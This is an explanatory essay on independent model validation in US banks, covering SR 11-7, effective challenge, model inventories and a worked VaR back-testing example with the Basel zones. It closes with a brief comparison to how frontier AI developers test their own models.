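# Independent Model Validation in Banks and Its Use as a Template for AI Oversight

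## Why bank supervisors wanted models checked by other people

Banks rely on quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Independent model validation means having those models checked by people who neither built them nor use them. From April 2011 to April 2026, a joint text, the 2011 guidance, described how US bank supervisors expected banks to do this. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The practice is older than the guidance and grew partly out of problems that examiners, the supervisors' inspectors, saw at banks that relied on models.

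### A credit score, and two ways it can do harm

A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as missed payments and current debts, to calculate a number that ranks her against other applicants by how likely she is to repay. Lenders had used such models for more than fifty years when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, wrote to those banks about them. Some models score new applicants, while others help set credit limits for existing customers or flag likely fraud (OCC, 1997).

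All of these are models under the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input part (here the credit file and any assumptions), a processing part (the scoring formula) and a reporting part (what the loan officer sees on the screen). The definition also covered methods that drew on expert judgment, provided that their output was a number.

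Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Suppose a bank earns $500 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each loan that defaults, so it breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. Its scorecard predicts that 3% of 1,000 applicants will default, so the bank lends to all of them and expects a profit of $335,000. If 10% default, it loses $50,000.

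The agencies named two sources of model risk. First, the model may be faulty, for example because a programmer entered missing incomes as high ones, or because the developers estimated the formula from boom years in which almost everybody repaid. Second, the bank may misuse a sound model, for example by applying a scorecard built on credit-card customers to small businesses. A bank can also end up misusing a model without deciding to, because its customers or markets change while the formula stays the same.

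OCC examiners had seen the second problem by 1997. They found banks using scorecards for products, applicants and regions they weren't developed for, without checking that they still worked, and staff too poorly trained to monitor the scorecards' performance. Eugene Ludwig, then Comptroller, told reporters that scoring models "can be used well or badly," according to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*.

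Whether a model is faulty or misused affects who should check it and when. A reviewer who reads the code line by line may well catch the miscoded incomes but will find nothing wrong with the credit-card scorecard, which becomes a problem only when someone uses it to assess a bakery.

### Why the builder and the user are poor judges

The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that a model's developers were an important source of information about it. But they wrote that a developer "cannot be relied on as an objective or sole source" when a bank judges the model's quality, and that validators should generally have no stake in whether the model passes.

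The agencies were more pointed about users, whose challenges to a model they called asymmetric. The lending department has to live with a bad scorecard's results, but a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume will protest when the scorecard turns away customers he thinks are good and has little reason to protest when it accepts customers who will default in two years. The agencies also thought users' challenges were narrow, since users look hardest at whatever affects their own pay, and warned that users may take a run of good results as proof that the model is fine. That mistake is easiest to make in a boom, when few borrowers default whatever their score, and the agencies wanted validation to act as a check in exactly those periods.

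Supervisors were also concerned about deliberate misuse of models. In *Model Validation* (2000), the first US guidance devoted to the subject, the OCC pointed out that a modest change in the assumed volatility of interest rates can shrink a bank's estimated exposure or raise the estimated value of a derivative. A trader could use such a change to hide a loss or a breached limit, and senior managers would generally not notice. The OCC therefore called it best practice to document every change to a model and send it for independent review.

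A second person can also catch honest mistakes. For simple models, the OCC suggested having someone build an identical model from scratch and comparing the results. If the two agree precisely, it is very unlikely that both contain the same mistake. This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the two builders actually being independent. If both load the same corrupted data file, their results will agree and both will be wrong. The OCC itself cautioned that an otherwise sound validation may miss errors in the data, and it wanted banks to audit the inputs separately.

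The OCC's evidence was thin by the standards of a research paper. The agency reported "several instances" in which decision makers had relied on wrong estimates, or had read too much into right ones, with serious consequences for their bank's reputation and profits. It reported many more in which banks escaped large losses only by luck, but it named no banks and gave no figures. It also noted that banks that tested models bought from vendors often found material errors, which suggests that a widely sold model can still be flawed. The case for separate checkers therefore rested on examiners' experience and an argument about incentives, both plausible. The OCC conceded that validation can be costly, particularly for smaller banks, and asked for independence from the builders only "to the extent feasible."

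### The agencies, and what guidance can demand

A bank's charter largely determines which federal agency supervises it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025). The OCC oversees nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve oversees state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as the holding companies that own most banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees the remaining state-chartered banks and insures deposits at all three kinds, up to $250,000 for each depositor's account. Banks pay for the insurance, but the government backs it, which is much of the reason a bank's bad scorecard is a public concern. If enough loans go bad, the losses can pass from the shareholders to the insurance fund and eventually to taxpayers.

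These agencies can issue regulations, which carry out acts of Congress and are legally binding, but the 2011 text was supervisory guidance, which is not binding. An agency uses guidance to explain how it intends to use its discretion and to give examples of practices it considers safe and sound. Under the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), a binding rule, examiners may not criticize a bank for "violating" guidance, and the agency may not bring an enforcement action on that ground.

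The distinction between guidance and binding rules is less clear in practice. Under the 2021 rule, examiners may still cite guidance as an example of good risk management, and the Federal Reserve kept its practice of criticizing deficient conduct before it amounts to a breach of law. So although a bank could not violate the 2011 guidance, an examiner could fault it for weak controls over its models and cite the guidance as an example of stronger ones. The OCC had already written in 2000 that managing risk with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice," using the language of a legal standard that banks must meet. Two public interest groups opposed the 2021 rule, and one argued that it would signal to banks that they had wider discretion to ignore guidance.

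Validation was also a legal duty for some banks. Capital rules let certain large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and explicitly required validation of those models.

### From validation in 2000 to the whole life of a model in 2011

In 1996 the Basel Committee, the international body in which bank supervisors agree on common standards, allowed banks to use their own models to set the capital they held against trading risks. A bank whose model showed less risk could hold less capital, so banks could gain financially from models that understated risk. Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015), in *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis*, date the first independent validation units inside banks to the same period, the mid to late 1990s.

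Three consultants at Oliver Wyman describe a case from 1998 in which an outsider might have caught a risky assumption. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed that year, bought corporate bonds and hedged them by betting against US Treasury bonds. It assumed a correlation of about 96% between the two, which implied a monthly volatility of 8.1% for the combined position. At a correlation of 85%, the volatility would have been 19.2%. The actual correlation had been as low as 75% in 1992, which a reviewer could have found by looking back six years, using no mathematics beyond the fund's own.

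The OCC issued Bulletin 2000-16, on model validation, on May 30, 2000. The agency asked for an independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with what later happened. The OCC (2000) told the press that all its examinations by then included a review of how banks validated their models. It meant the bulletin for small banks with purchased models as much as for the largest banks.

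The financial crisis of 2007–2009 then provided some evidence of what validation alone had failed to prevent. Large banks used "economic capital models" to estimate how much capital they needed to survive a very bad year, typically aiming for about a 0.05% chance per year that losses would exceed the estimate. Brown and colleagues report a comparison of these estimates with actual losses at 16 institutions. At four of them, losses over the worst year of the crisis were at least 150% of the estimate. If each of the 16 had a 0.05% chance of exceeding its estimate, the expected number of such failures in a year would be 0.008. Some discount is justified because the crisis hit all the banks at once and the comparison picks out the worst year after the fact, but no reasonable discount would close the gap. The result also does not show that validators had examined and passed these models. Banks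 had adopted the models just as validation standards were emerging, and supervisors, who regarded them as internal tools, did not put them through standardized, formal review.

A different failure involved the Gaussian copula, a formula banks used to estimate how likely many loans were to default together. In its common form it treated correlation as a constant, a weakness specialists knew well. Brown and colleagues quote a magazine account in which investment banks repeatedly asked Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, to explain the formula, and each time he told them it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. Banks kept using it, and Brown and colleagues judge that they did so without appropriate governance. Another validation report listing the formula's limits would have told those banks little they didn't know, and they had nobody with the authority to act on it.

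On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced bulletin 2000-16 with the joint guidance and widened the subject from validation to "model risk management," which also covers how banks develop, use and govern models. Neither agency mentioned the crisis in its cover letter. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) cites supervisory and industry experience "over the past several years." The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) adds that banks were applying models to more complex products and to more ambitious tasks, such as measuring risk across a whole enterprise, and that new capital rules had prompted some of this.

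The definition of model risk supplies a better reason than either letter. If half the danger lies in misusing sound models, a check before launch covers at most the other half. Somebody also has to know what the model is for, notice when a department uses it for something else, and be able to stop that. The agencies therefore expected developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose, banks to keep an inventory of their models, boards to keep model risk within their tolerance, and internal auditors to assess whether the whole arrangement worked. Their guiding principle was "effective challenge," critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Some of this was already in the 2000 bulletin, which included expectations for a catalogue of models, audit oversight and control over changes to code. The OCC called the old text fully consistent with the new one and kept validation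 at the core, so the new guidance changed the scope more than the direction.

The FDIC formally adopted the guidance in June 2017, later than the other two agencies. It had already been applying the text to the larger and more complex banks under its supervision for some time, according to *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017). In its *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the FDIC exempted most banks with less than $1 billion in assets, on the grounds that they seldom use models in complex or significant ways, and clarified that tools for simple arithmetic are not models. All three agencies then used substantially the same text until April 17, 2026, when they replaced it with a looser one.

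### The same question for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely test their own products. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and mostly their own employees judge whether a new model has such a capability. Some also bring in external evaluators, outside bodies that test a model or review the developer's evidence about it, usually by agreement with the developer. The people who run the tests may be competent and honest, but bank supervisors did not want the people who built scorecards to have the last word on their own work, even though most of them presumably were too.

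Through the 2011 version of their regime, bank supervisors spent fifteen years trying to separate the people who build models from the people who check them, inside companies under commercial pressure. It is unclear which parts of that regime could be used to organize the review of frontier AI models, either within the developers or outside them. The agencies designed it for models that produce numerical estimates, many of which a bank can later compare with what happened, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope of the replacement. The harm from frontier AI may also fall on different people. The Federal Reserve and OCC could argue that the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk of its models, so its management has a selfish reason to want an honest check. Much of the harm that people fear from frontier AI would fall outside the company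 that built it, which strengthens the case for a separate checker and weakens the case for trusting one who works only for the developer.

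## What makes a challenge effective

Appointing a separate checker may not help a bank if the checker doesn't understand the model or can't make anyone act on the findings. The Federal Reserve and OCC tried to address this with their principle of effective challenge, which called for critics who are objective, know enough to find a model's limits, and can get it changed. They wrote that such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, which roughly match those three requirements.

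Incentives here are reasons to look for faults and report them. The agencies thought greater separation from model development strengthened these incentives, and that pay and corporate culture could also support them. A bank could tie validators' pay and performance reviews directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. The agencies didn't explain how to measure these things, which is the hard part. A bank that pays for each fault found will probably get long lists of trivial ones. Validators paid out of the lending department's profits have the same incentives as the loan officer. Someone competent has to read the validation reports and judge their quality.

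Competence meant both technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A good statistician who has never seen a loan file might confirm that the developers estimated the scoring formula correctly, without realizing that loan officers guess at incomes when applicants leave the field blank.

To give validators influence, the agencies wanted them to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person they reported to needed enough standing, through rank, title, reporting lines or assigned duties, to get problems fixed promptly and properly. Senior management also had to support the work, and control staff needed the authority to restrict a model's use. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were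 resolved. In a 2021 booklet for its examiners, the OCC added that access to the board or its committees promotes effective challenge. The OCC (2026) rescinded the booklet together with the guidance.

### Why users' objections are not enough

A model's users often meet two of the three conditions, competence and influence. Loan officers know the customers, and the head of lending may well have more influence than any validator. The Federal Reserve and OCC valued this, and considered managers' questions healthy when the questions made developers explain and justify their assumptions. But users have little incentive to object to errors that favor them, which is more harmful than it may seem.

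Suppose a scorecard is wrong about 100 equally large groups of applicants, too harsh on 50 and too generous to 50, all by the same amount. The lending department notices the harsh mistakes, which turn away customers, and gets the developers to correct 40 of them, but only 5 of the generous ones. The scorecard looks much better because it now makes 55 mistakes instead of 100. But the harsh and generous mistakes used to cancel out in the bank's forecast of total defaults. Now 45 of the remaining 55 are generous, so the bank will underestimate its losses.

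The agencies said users may also stay silent because a model barely affects their own results, because changing it would hurt their business line, or because change in general seems expensive or difficult. If a model estimates the whole bank's losses in a severe recession, an error in it may not affect any user for years. The agencies therefore told banks to consider the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from people outside the business that uses the model.

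### What the agencies meant by independence

The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that validation involves "a degree of independence" from development and use. They valued independence because it helps align validators' incentives with the goals of validation, and called it "not an end in itself." Separate reporting lines could support independence, but the agencies wanted it "judged by actions and outcomes," since a bank might have other ways to keep a review objective. They suggested checking whether the documentation was complete and clear, which issues objective reviewers had raised, and what management had done about them. By this standard, a validation unit that has never raised a serious issue does badly, even if it has separate offices and its own executive.

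The agencies also let developers and users do some of the validation themselves, because they were sometimes the best people for it, provided an independent party critically reviewed their work and did additional work of its own.

Reviewers need to run their own tests because a developer's report contains only the tests that the developer thought of and was willing to include. Suppose a developer tests her scorecard on applicants from five states and it performs well. A reviewer who reads her report can confirm that the calculations are correct, but he will learn that the scorecard fails in a sixth state, where the bank has just started lending, only if he runs another test.

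According to the OCC's booklet, how separate validators were from developers in practice depended on the bank's size. At large or complex banks, independent risk staff or an outside firm typically validated the models. At small, noncomplex banks, developers and validators might work in the same unit and report to the same person. The OCC wanted additional controls in that case, such as having a management committee vote on disagreements, with the person who oversees both groups typically abstaining. This safeguard is fairly weak because it helps only once a disagreement is in the open, and a validator whose boss also manages the developers may prefer not to raise one.

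The agencies made examiners' work harder by allowing this flexibility. An examiner can check a reporting line in five minutes, but judging outcomes takes time and skill, and the most important outcomes, such as large losses, are rare and come late.

### Why a strong condition does not make up for a weak one

Suppose that a bank's validators look for a given flaw with probability 0.9, find it with probability 0.6 if they look, and get it fixed with probability 0.5 if they find it. The bank then fixes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, or 27%, of its models' flaws. Incentives mainly affect the first probability, competence the second, and influence the third. The table shows the effect of changing one probability at a time.

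**Illustration with invented numbers: the share of flaws that a bank fixes**

| Validators | Look for the flaw | Find it | Get it fixed | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Fully independent | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% |
| More skilled | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| More influential | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Without any influence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0% |

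Full independence adds only three percentage points because this bank already scored high on independence. The three original numbers average about 0.67, so an inspector who averaged separate grades for each condition would think the unit was decent, even though almost three-quarters of the flaws remain after its review. The conditions are also less separate in practice than in the table. Validators whom managers always ignore will probably look less hard for flaws, so weak influence would lower the first number as well.

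Research on internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own controls and records, provides some evidence for multiplying rather than adding. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that audit departments improved their companies' financial reporting only when they were both competent and independent. The study used survey answers from 189 chief internal auditors at large US companies for fiscal 2009. It measured competence by the average hourly cost of the department's budgeted resources, and independence partly by the board audit committee's influence over the department compared with management's. An earlier study by other researchers added up equally weighted signs of competence and independence and got mixed results, as one would expect if strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

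I would not put much weight on this study. Hourly cost is a crude measure of skill, well-run companies may have both better auditors and cleaner accounts, and auditing accounts isn't the same as validating models. The study also covers auditors' ability to detect a misstatement and their willingness to report it, but doesn't separately test whether they could get it corrected. The case that influence matters rests more on logic, since a flaw that validators find is still there if nobody fixes it.

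### The record of changed models

A bank can easily write validators' authority into a policy, so formal arrangements may reveal little. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* cites an earlier finding that 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the audit committee. If nearly all audit departments have the same reporting line, it can't show which ones are independent.

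The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a harder test, in which validators could demonstrate their influence by "a pattern of actual instances" where the bank had appropriately changed a model or its use because of validation. Changes in use count because a sound model can still do harm when a bank misuses it. For example, a validator who stops the lending department from applying a credit-card scorecard to bakeries has shown influence even if the model stays the same.

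An outsider can check a record of the changes that validators prompted, and it is harder to fake than an organization chart, but it can make validators look more or less effective than they are. A bank with few changes may have weak validators or good models. Its developers may also expect a tough review and fix flaws beforehand, in which case very influential validators would have few changes to their name. A long list of changes may consist mostly of reworded documentation. The record also covers only the flaws that validators found, so a unit that misses nine flaws in ten can still show that every flaw it found was fixed.

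Comparing the changes with the findings would be more informative: how many serious problems validators reported, what share of them led to a change, and how long the changes took. Banks that followed the guidance would have had the data, since the agencies wanted them to document model issues and their resolution. Exemptions from validation are also informative. Control staff could temporarily excuse a model from the usual validation procedures, subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use. If most of these exemptions last for years, the validators have little influence, regardless of the policy. The OCC noted that reports to the board may include the number of models with temporary exemptions, with overdue validations, and in use without any validation.

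### How close validators should be to developers

The table was calculated as if a bank could raise independence without changing anything else. In practice, people further from the developers may also know less about the model. Suppose the bank in the example replaces its validators with an outside firm that looks for every flaw but finds only half of them. The bank now fixes 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of flaws, slightly fewer than before. But if bad incentives had led its own validators to look for only 30% of flaws, the bank would have fixed just 9%, and the outside firm would be a large improvement. The right amount of independence therefore depends on how bad the incentives are to begin with.

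The Federal Reserve and OCC thought outside reviewers could bring added knowledge and another level of challenge, but told banks to weigh that against their cost and the time they need to understand internal data and systems. They also expected someone inside the bank to be able to understand and evaluate the reviewers' work.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured a similar trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists judge grant applications. It found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise weakly outweighed the harm from bias.

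*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft, describes the method and gives preliminary figures. Li linked almost 100,000 NIH grant applications to the committees that reviewed them and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited her work in the previous five years. Good applicants get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised her chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving her application by a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Yet if committees had treated these applicants like those without such ties, the quality of the research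 that the NIH funded, measured by later publications and citations, would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

A reviewer who favors his own field has a milder conflict of interest than a developer whose bonus depends on the model passing. Li's results are therefore evidence for hiring validators who have built similar models elsewhere, but only weak evidence for letting developers approve their own models.

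Research on tools that predict violence comes closer to the developer's situation. Like credit scorecards, these tools use facts about a person to estimate a risk. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies by the tools' designers with independent ones. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about one such tool, the designers' studies found predictive validity (how well assessments matched later behavior) twice as high as the independent studies did.

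This doesn't prove that the designers skewed their results, because they may use their own tools more skillfully. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review, acknowledges that developers often take part in early validation because of their specialized expertise, but warns that their involvement may inflate the results. Either explanation would give a bank reason to want a second validation. If a scorecard predicts well only when its builder enters the data, the bank needs to find out how well it predicts when ordinary loan officers do.

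Outside checkers can also gain knowledge over time. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* examined one large audit firm's internal ratings of 265 US audits. According to the University of Kentucky's *Have You Kept Your Auditor Too Long*, first-year audits were more likely to get a low rating, and quality improved significantly afterwards. This fits the agencies' warning about the time outsiders need. However, IFAC, the international accountants' federation, notes that the firm oversampled risky audits and that the ratings were subjective.

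Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show that the usual tests in this field suffer from selection bias because they compare long relationships with short ones instead of following each relationship over time. If bad audits tend to end a relationship early, the auditors who remain will look as if they have learned, even if they were better from the start. Auditors seem very likely to learn something, but how much is uncertain.

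A bank can avoid part of the trade-off because the agencies defined independence mainly by responsibility and stake, and a validator can know a model well without having either. The bank can give her the developers' code, data and time without making her eligible for their bonuses. Career interests are harder to separate, because validators who hope to join a development team have a reason to be lenient with it. Abbott and colleagues identified a similar threat to independence in companies that use internal audit as a training ground for managers, since auditors who hope to join management may hesitate to report problems. The agencies addressed validators' career interests only in general terms, by asking banks to identify and deal with conflicts of interest.

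## How a bank validates a model, step by step

The 2011 guidance left each bank to decide much of what its validators should check and when, so the example below is one arrangement that would have been consistent with it. The example follows a model that estimates value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a chosen share of days, here 1%.

The bank's trading desk owns corporate bonds and hedges them by betting against Treasury bonds, as Long-Term Capital Management did. Each side of the position has a standard deviation of $10 million a day, which is roughly the size of a typical gain or loss. The model assumes a correlation of 0.92 between the two bond markets, so gains on one side mostly offset losses on the other. The combined position has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.92 × 10 × 10) = $4 million. If daily results follow a normal distribution,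 losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the model's VaR is $9.3 million.

### From the inventory to approval

A bank can only validate the models it knows about. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected model owners, usually the business units that use the models, to report new and changed models promptly. The regulators also expected a specific party to keep an inventory for the whole firm. Each entry described the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, named the people responsible for it, and stated how long the bank expected it to remain valid. A variant that needed its own validation had a separate entry.

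The OCC added in its examiners' booklet that an inventory may record whether one model feeds another. That would help here, because the VaR model takes its bond prices from a separate pricing model. An error in the pricing model would spread to the VaR figure, and a validator who looked only at the VaR model could easily miss it.

The bank then rates the model's importance, which largely determines how much scrutiny it gets. According to the OCC, banks often based these ratings on a model's complexity, uncertainty and materiality, and on its links to other models. The VaR model is simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet, but the bank uses it to limit the desk's trading and to calculate capital, so it gets a high rating. The desk shouldn't make the final decision on the rating, because a low one would get the desk a lighter review.

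**One possible division of the work on the VaR model**

| Step | The validator receives | The validator delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The owner's description of the model and its use | Questions about gaps, and a view on which variants need separate validation |
| Ranking | The size of the portfolio and the decisions that depend on VaR | A rating and a plan for how deeply and how often to test |
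| Review before first use | Documentation, code, data and the developers' test results | A report on the tests, the model's limits and any deficiencies |
| Approval | The developers' and owner's answers to the findings | A recommendation to approve, restrict or reject the model |
| Use and monitoring | Daily VaR figures, trading results, overrides and code changes | Warnings when performance slips or the desk breaches a limit |
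| Periodic review | The year's monitoring results and a list of changes | A decision to affirm the earlier validation, update it or redo it |

The agencies wanted validation reports to open with a clear summary of the model's purpose, main limitations and key assumptions, because the managers who act on a report may not be able to follow the statistics. If a bank couldn't validate a model before first use, for example because it lacked data, it was supposed to document that, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. The OCC noted that senior management or the board sometimes provisionally approved a model with unresolved issues.

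### Checking the design

The agencies named three core elements of validation: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. A new model has no live results, so before its first use the validator mostly evaluates conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose.

She starts with the developers' documentation, which the agencies wanted to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and its limits. Market returns often have "fat tails" (more extreme days than a normal distribution implies), so she asks why the developers chose a normal distribution and what the VaR would be under an alternative. She also checks whether the data represent the conditions in which the bank will use the model. If the developers estimated the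 0.92 correlation from three calm years, it may be badly wrong in a turbulent one.

A sensitivity test shows how much that would matter. The validator changes the correlation, leaves everything else alone and recalculates.

**How the VaR model depends on one assumption**

| Actual correlation | Correct 99% VaR | Share of days on which $9.3 million covers the loss | Expected days with larger losses, out of 250 |
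|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | $9.3 million | 99% | 2.5 |
| 0.88 | $11.4 million | 97% | 7 |
| 0.82 | $14.0 million | 94% | 15 |
| 0.68 | $18.6 million | 88% | 30 |

A fall in the correlation from 0.92 to 0.68 doubles the VaR. The agencies said a model may be unstable if small changes in input cause unexpectedly large changes in output. They also suggested changing several inputs at once to find interactions that aren't obvious. If the correlation falls to 0.68 and both sides of the position also become 50% more volatile, the VaR triples to $28 million.

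The validator also tests extreme inputs. At a correlation of 1, the two sides cancel and the model gives a VaR of zero for a position of any size. A desk that increased its position whenever its VaR was low could build up an enormous position. The validator might therefore recommend approval on condition that the desk also obeys a limit on the size of each side, and that the bank stops relying on the model if the measured correlation drops below 0.88.

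### Monitoring after approval

Monitoring begins when the bank first uses the model for real business. It includes process verification, which checks that the data are still accurate and complete and that the code does what the bank approved. The agencies wanted banks to log every code change and let only approved people make changes. They considered spreadsheets and similar homemade tools particularly prone to model risk. Process errors can occur even when the model's theory is sound. For example, if an overseas office's positions never reach the system, a correct formula will calculate VaR for an incomplete portfolio.

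Benchmarking compares the model with another source of estimates. The validator could apply the price changes of each of the last 500 days to today's portfolio and take about the fifth-largest loss as a rough 99% VaR. If that gives $12 million and the model gives $9.3 million, she has a difference to investigate but doesn't yet know which figure is better. The agencies pointed out that differences may come from the benchmark's data or methods. They also warned against taking too much comfort from agreement, since both models may rest on data from the same calm years.

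The third part of monitoring is analyzing overrides, cases where users ignore, alter or reverse the model's output. Suppose the head of market risk raised the VaR figure on 40 of the last 250 days because she thought the hedge looked unreliable. The agencies treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the model's performance, as a sign that the model may need revision. So the validator should check her adjustments against later results as well. If they helped, the developers should find out what she noticed and try to build it into the model. If they didn't, the bank has been replacing the model's decent estimates with worse ones.

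The agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year. The review could affirm the earlier validation or lead to more work. The agencies also considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, and expected banks to validate material changes before putting them into use. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC dropped the annual minimum and let the timing vary with the model.

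### A back-test, worked through

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what later happened, using data that was not used to build the model. For VaR, the bank counts the days on which it lost more than the model's figure, called exceedances or, by the Basel Committee, "exceptions". A correct 99% model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceedances in a year of 250 trading days.

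The actual number will vary by luck. If each day is independent of the others and has a probability p of an exceedance, the chance of exactly k exceedances in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

For a correct model, p is 0.01, and the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceedances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceedances would therefore wrongly reject about 11% of correct models. A model that covers only 97% of days has a p of 0.03 and averages 7.5 exceedances, but the same rule would wrongly accept about 13% of such models because they would show four or fewer.

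Under a normal distribution, the 99% level lies nearly 25% further from the average than the 97% level (2.33 standard deviations compared with 1.88). In the example, a true correlation of 0.88 is enough to turn the bank's 99% model into roughly a 97% one.

Moving the cut-off makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common. With a cut-off of seven, the supervisor would wrongly reject only 1.4% of correct models but wrongly accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage. For this reason, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) divided the results into three zones instead of using a single threshold. Supervisors set a bank's capital requirement by multiplying its risk estimate by at least three, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceedances. The Basel Committee's current text, *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, keeps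 the same zone boundaries but uses lower multipliers and calls the middle zone amber.

**The Basel zones for 250 trading days**

| Zone | Exceedances | Chance for a correct 99% model | Chance for a 97% model | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 12.8% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow or amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 65.1% | 3.40–3.85 | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 22.1% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

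The increases have a rough statistical basis. Five exceedances in 250 days correspond to 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss. Raising a multiplier of three by 14% gives about 3.4. The Committee said that fat tails could require larger increases, and that this influenced the ones it chose.

In the yellow zone, the Committee expected an increase unless the bank could show that its model was fundamentally sound. The bank might break the results down by trading unit to find the source of the problem, or explain each exceedance. A programming error, such as dividing by 250 where the formula needs 225, calls the basic integrity of the model into question. A sudden bout of volatility is a much less damaging explanation, because it may have caused exceedances at nearly every bank.

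Asking for more evidence in this zone makes sense because many of the flagged models may be fine. Suppose 90 of 100 banks have correct models and 10 have models with 97% coverage. On average, about 10 of the correct models and 9 of the bad ones will show five or more exceedances. More than half of the models outside the green zone would then be correct, even though a bad model is far more likely to land there than a correct one.

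In the red zone, the Committee wanted the increase to be practically automatic, with exceptions only in the most extraordinary circumstances. Bank supervisors rarely had a test in which a bad result raised a bank's costs with so little room for argument. A contributor to *Panel Discussion*, a set of published statements and comments, complained that the consequences of failing were vague and mostly left to the authorities' discretion, which is a reasonable description of the yellow zone but not of the red one.

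The test assumes that days are independent, so four exceedances in one week still count as green, although they suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn. It also ignores how large the losses were. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to look for clusters and to check other percentiles too. At the 95% level, a correct model should average 12.5 exceedances a year, which gives the validator more data.

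The test also depends on what counts as a loss. VaR is calculated for a portfolio that stays the same overnight, but the desk's actual results include fees and trades made during the day. If the bonds lose $10 million and the desk earns $1 million in fees, the reported loss is $9 million and no longer counts as an exceedance. The Committee's current text therefore requires banks to compare VaR with both the actual result and the result they would have had with unchanged positions, and to use whichever comparison gives more exceedances.

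With 1,000 days of data and a cut-off of 18 exceedances, both error rates from the example fall below 2%. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the bank would probably change its portfolio and perhaps the model. The Committee settled on a quarterly count of exceedances over the most recent twelve months.

In 1996, US agencies made back-testing part of a binding capital rule. The rule covered banks whose trading activity reached $1 billion or 10% of their assets. According to the FDIC, only a small number of the banks it supervised met either threshold.

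### Losses too rare to test

A validator can test a daily VaR model 250 times a year, but an economic capital model for a bank's loans only once. If such a model estimates the loss that the bank should exceed in one year out of 1,000, the validator would have to wait 2,500 years to expect 2.5 exceedances from a correct model, the same number as in the VaR test.

She can learn almost nothing from ten years without an exceedance. A correct model has a 99% chance of such a record, but a model whose "one-in-1,000-year" loss really occurs once every 100 years has a 90% chance of it. She would need about 300 years without an exceedance to rule out the second model at the usual 5% level of significance. Pooling ten years of data from 30 banks wouldn't be enough, because a recession hits all the banks at once. No bank will ever have enough data to confirm a model of such rare losses by back-testing,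 though a back-test can discredit one, as happened at several banks in the financial crisis.

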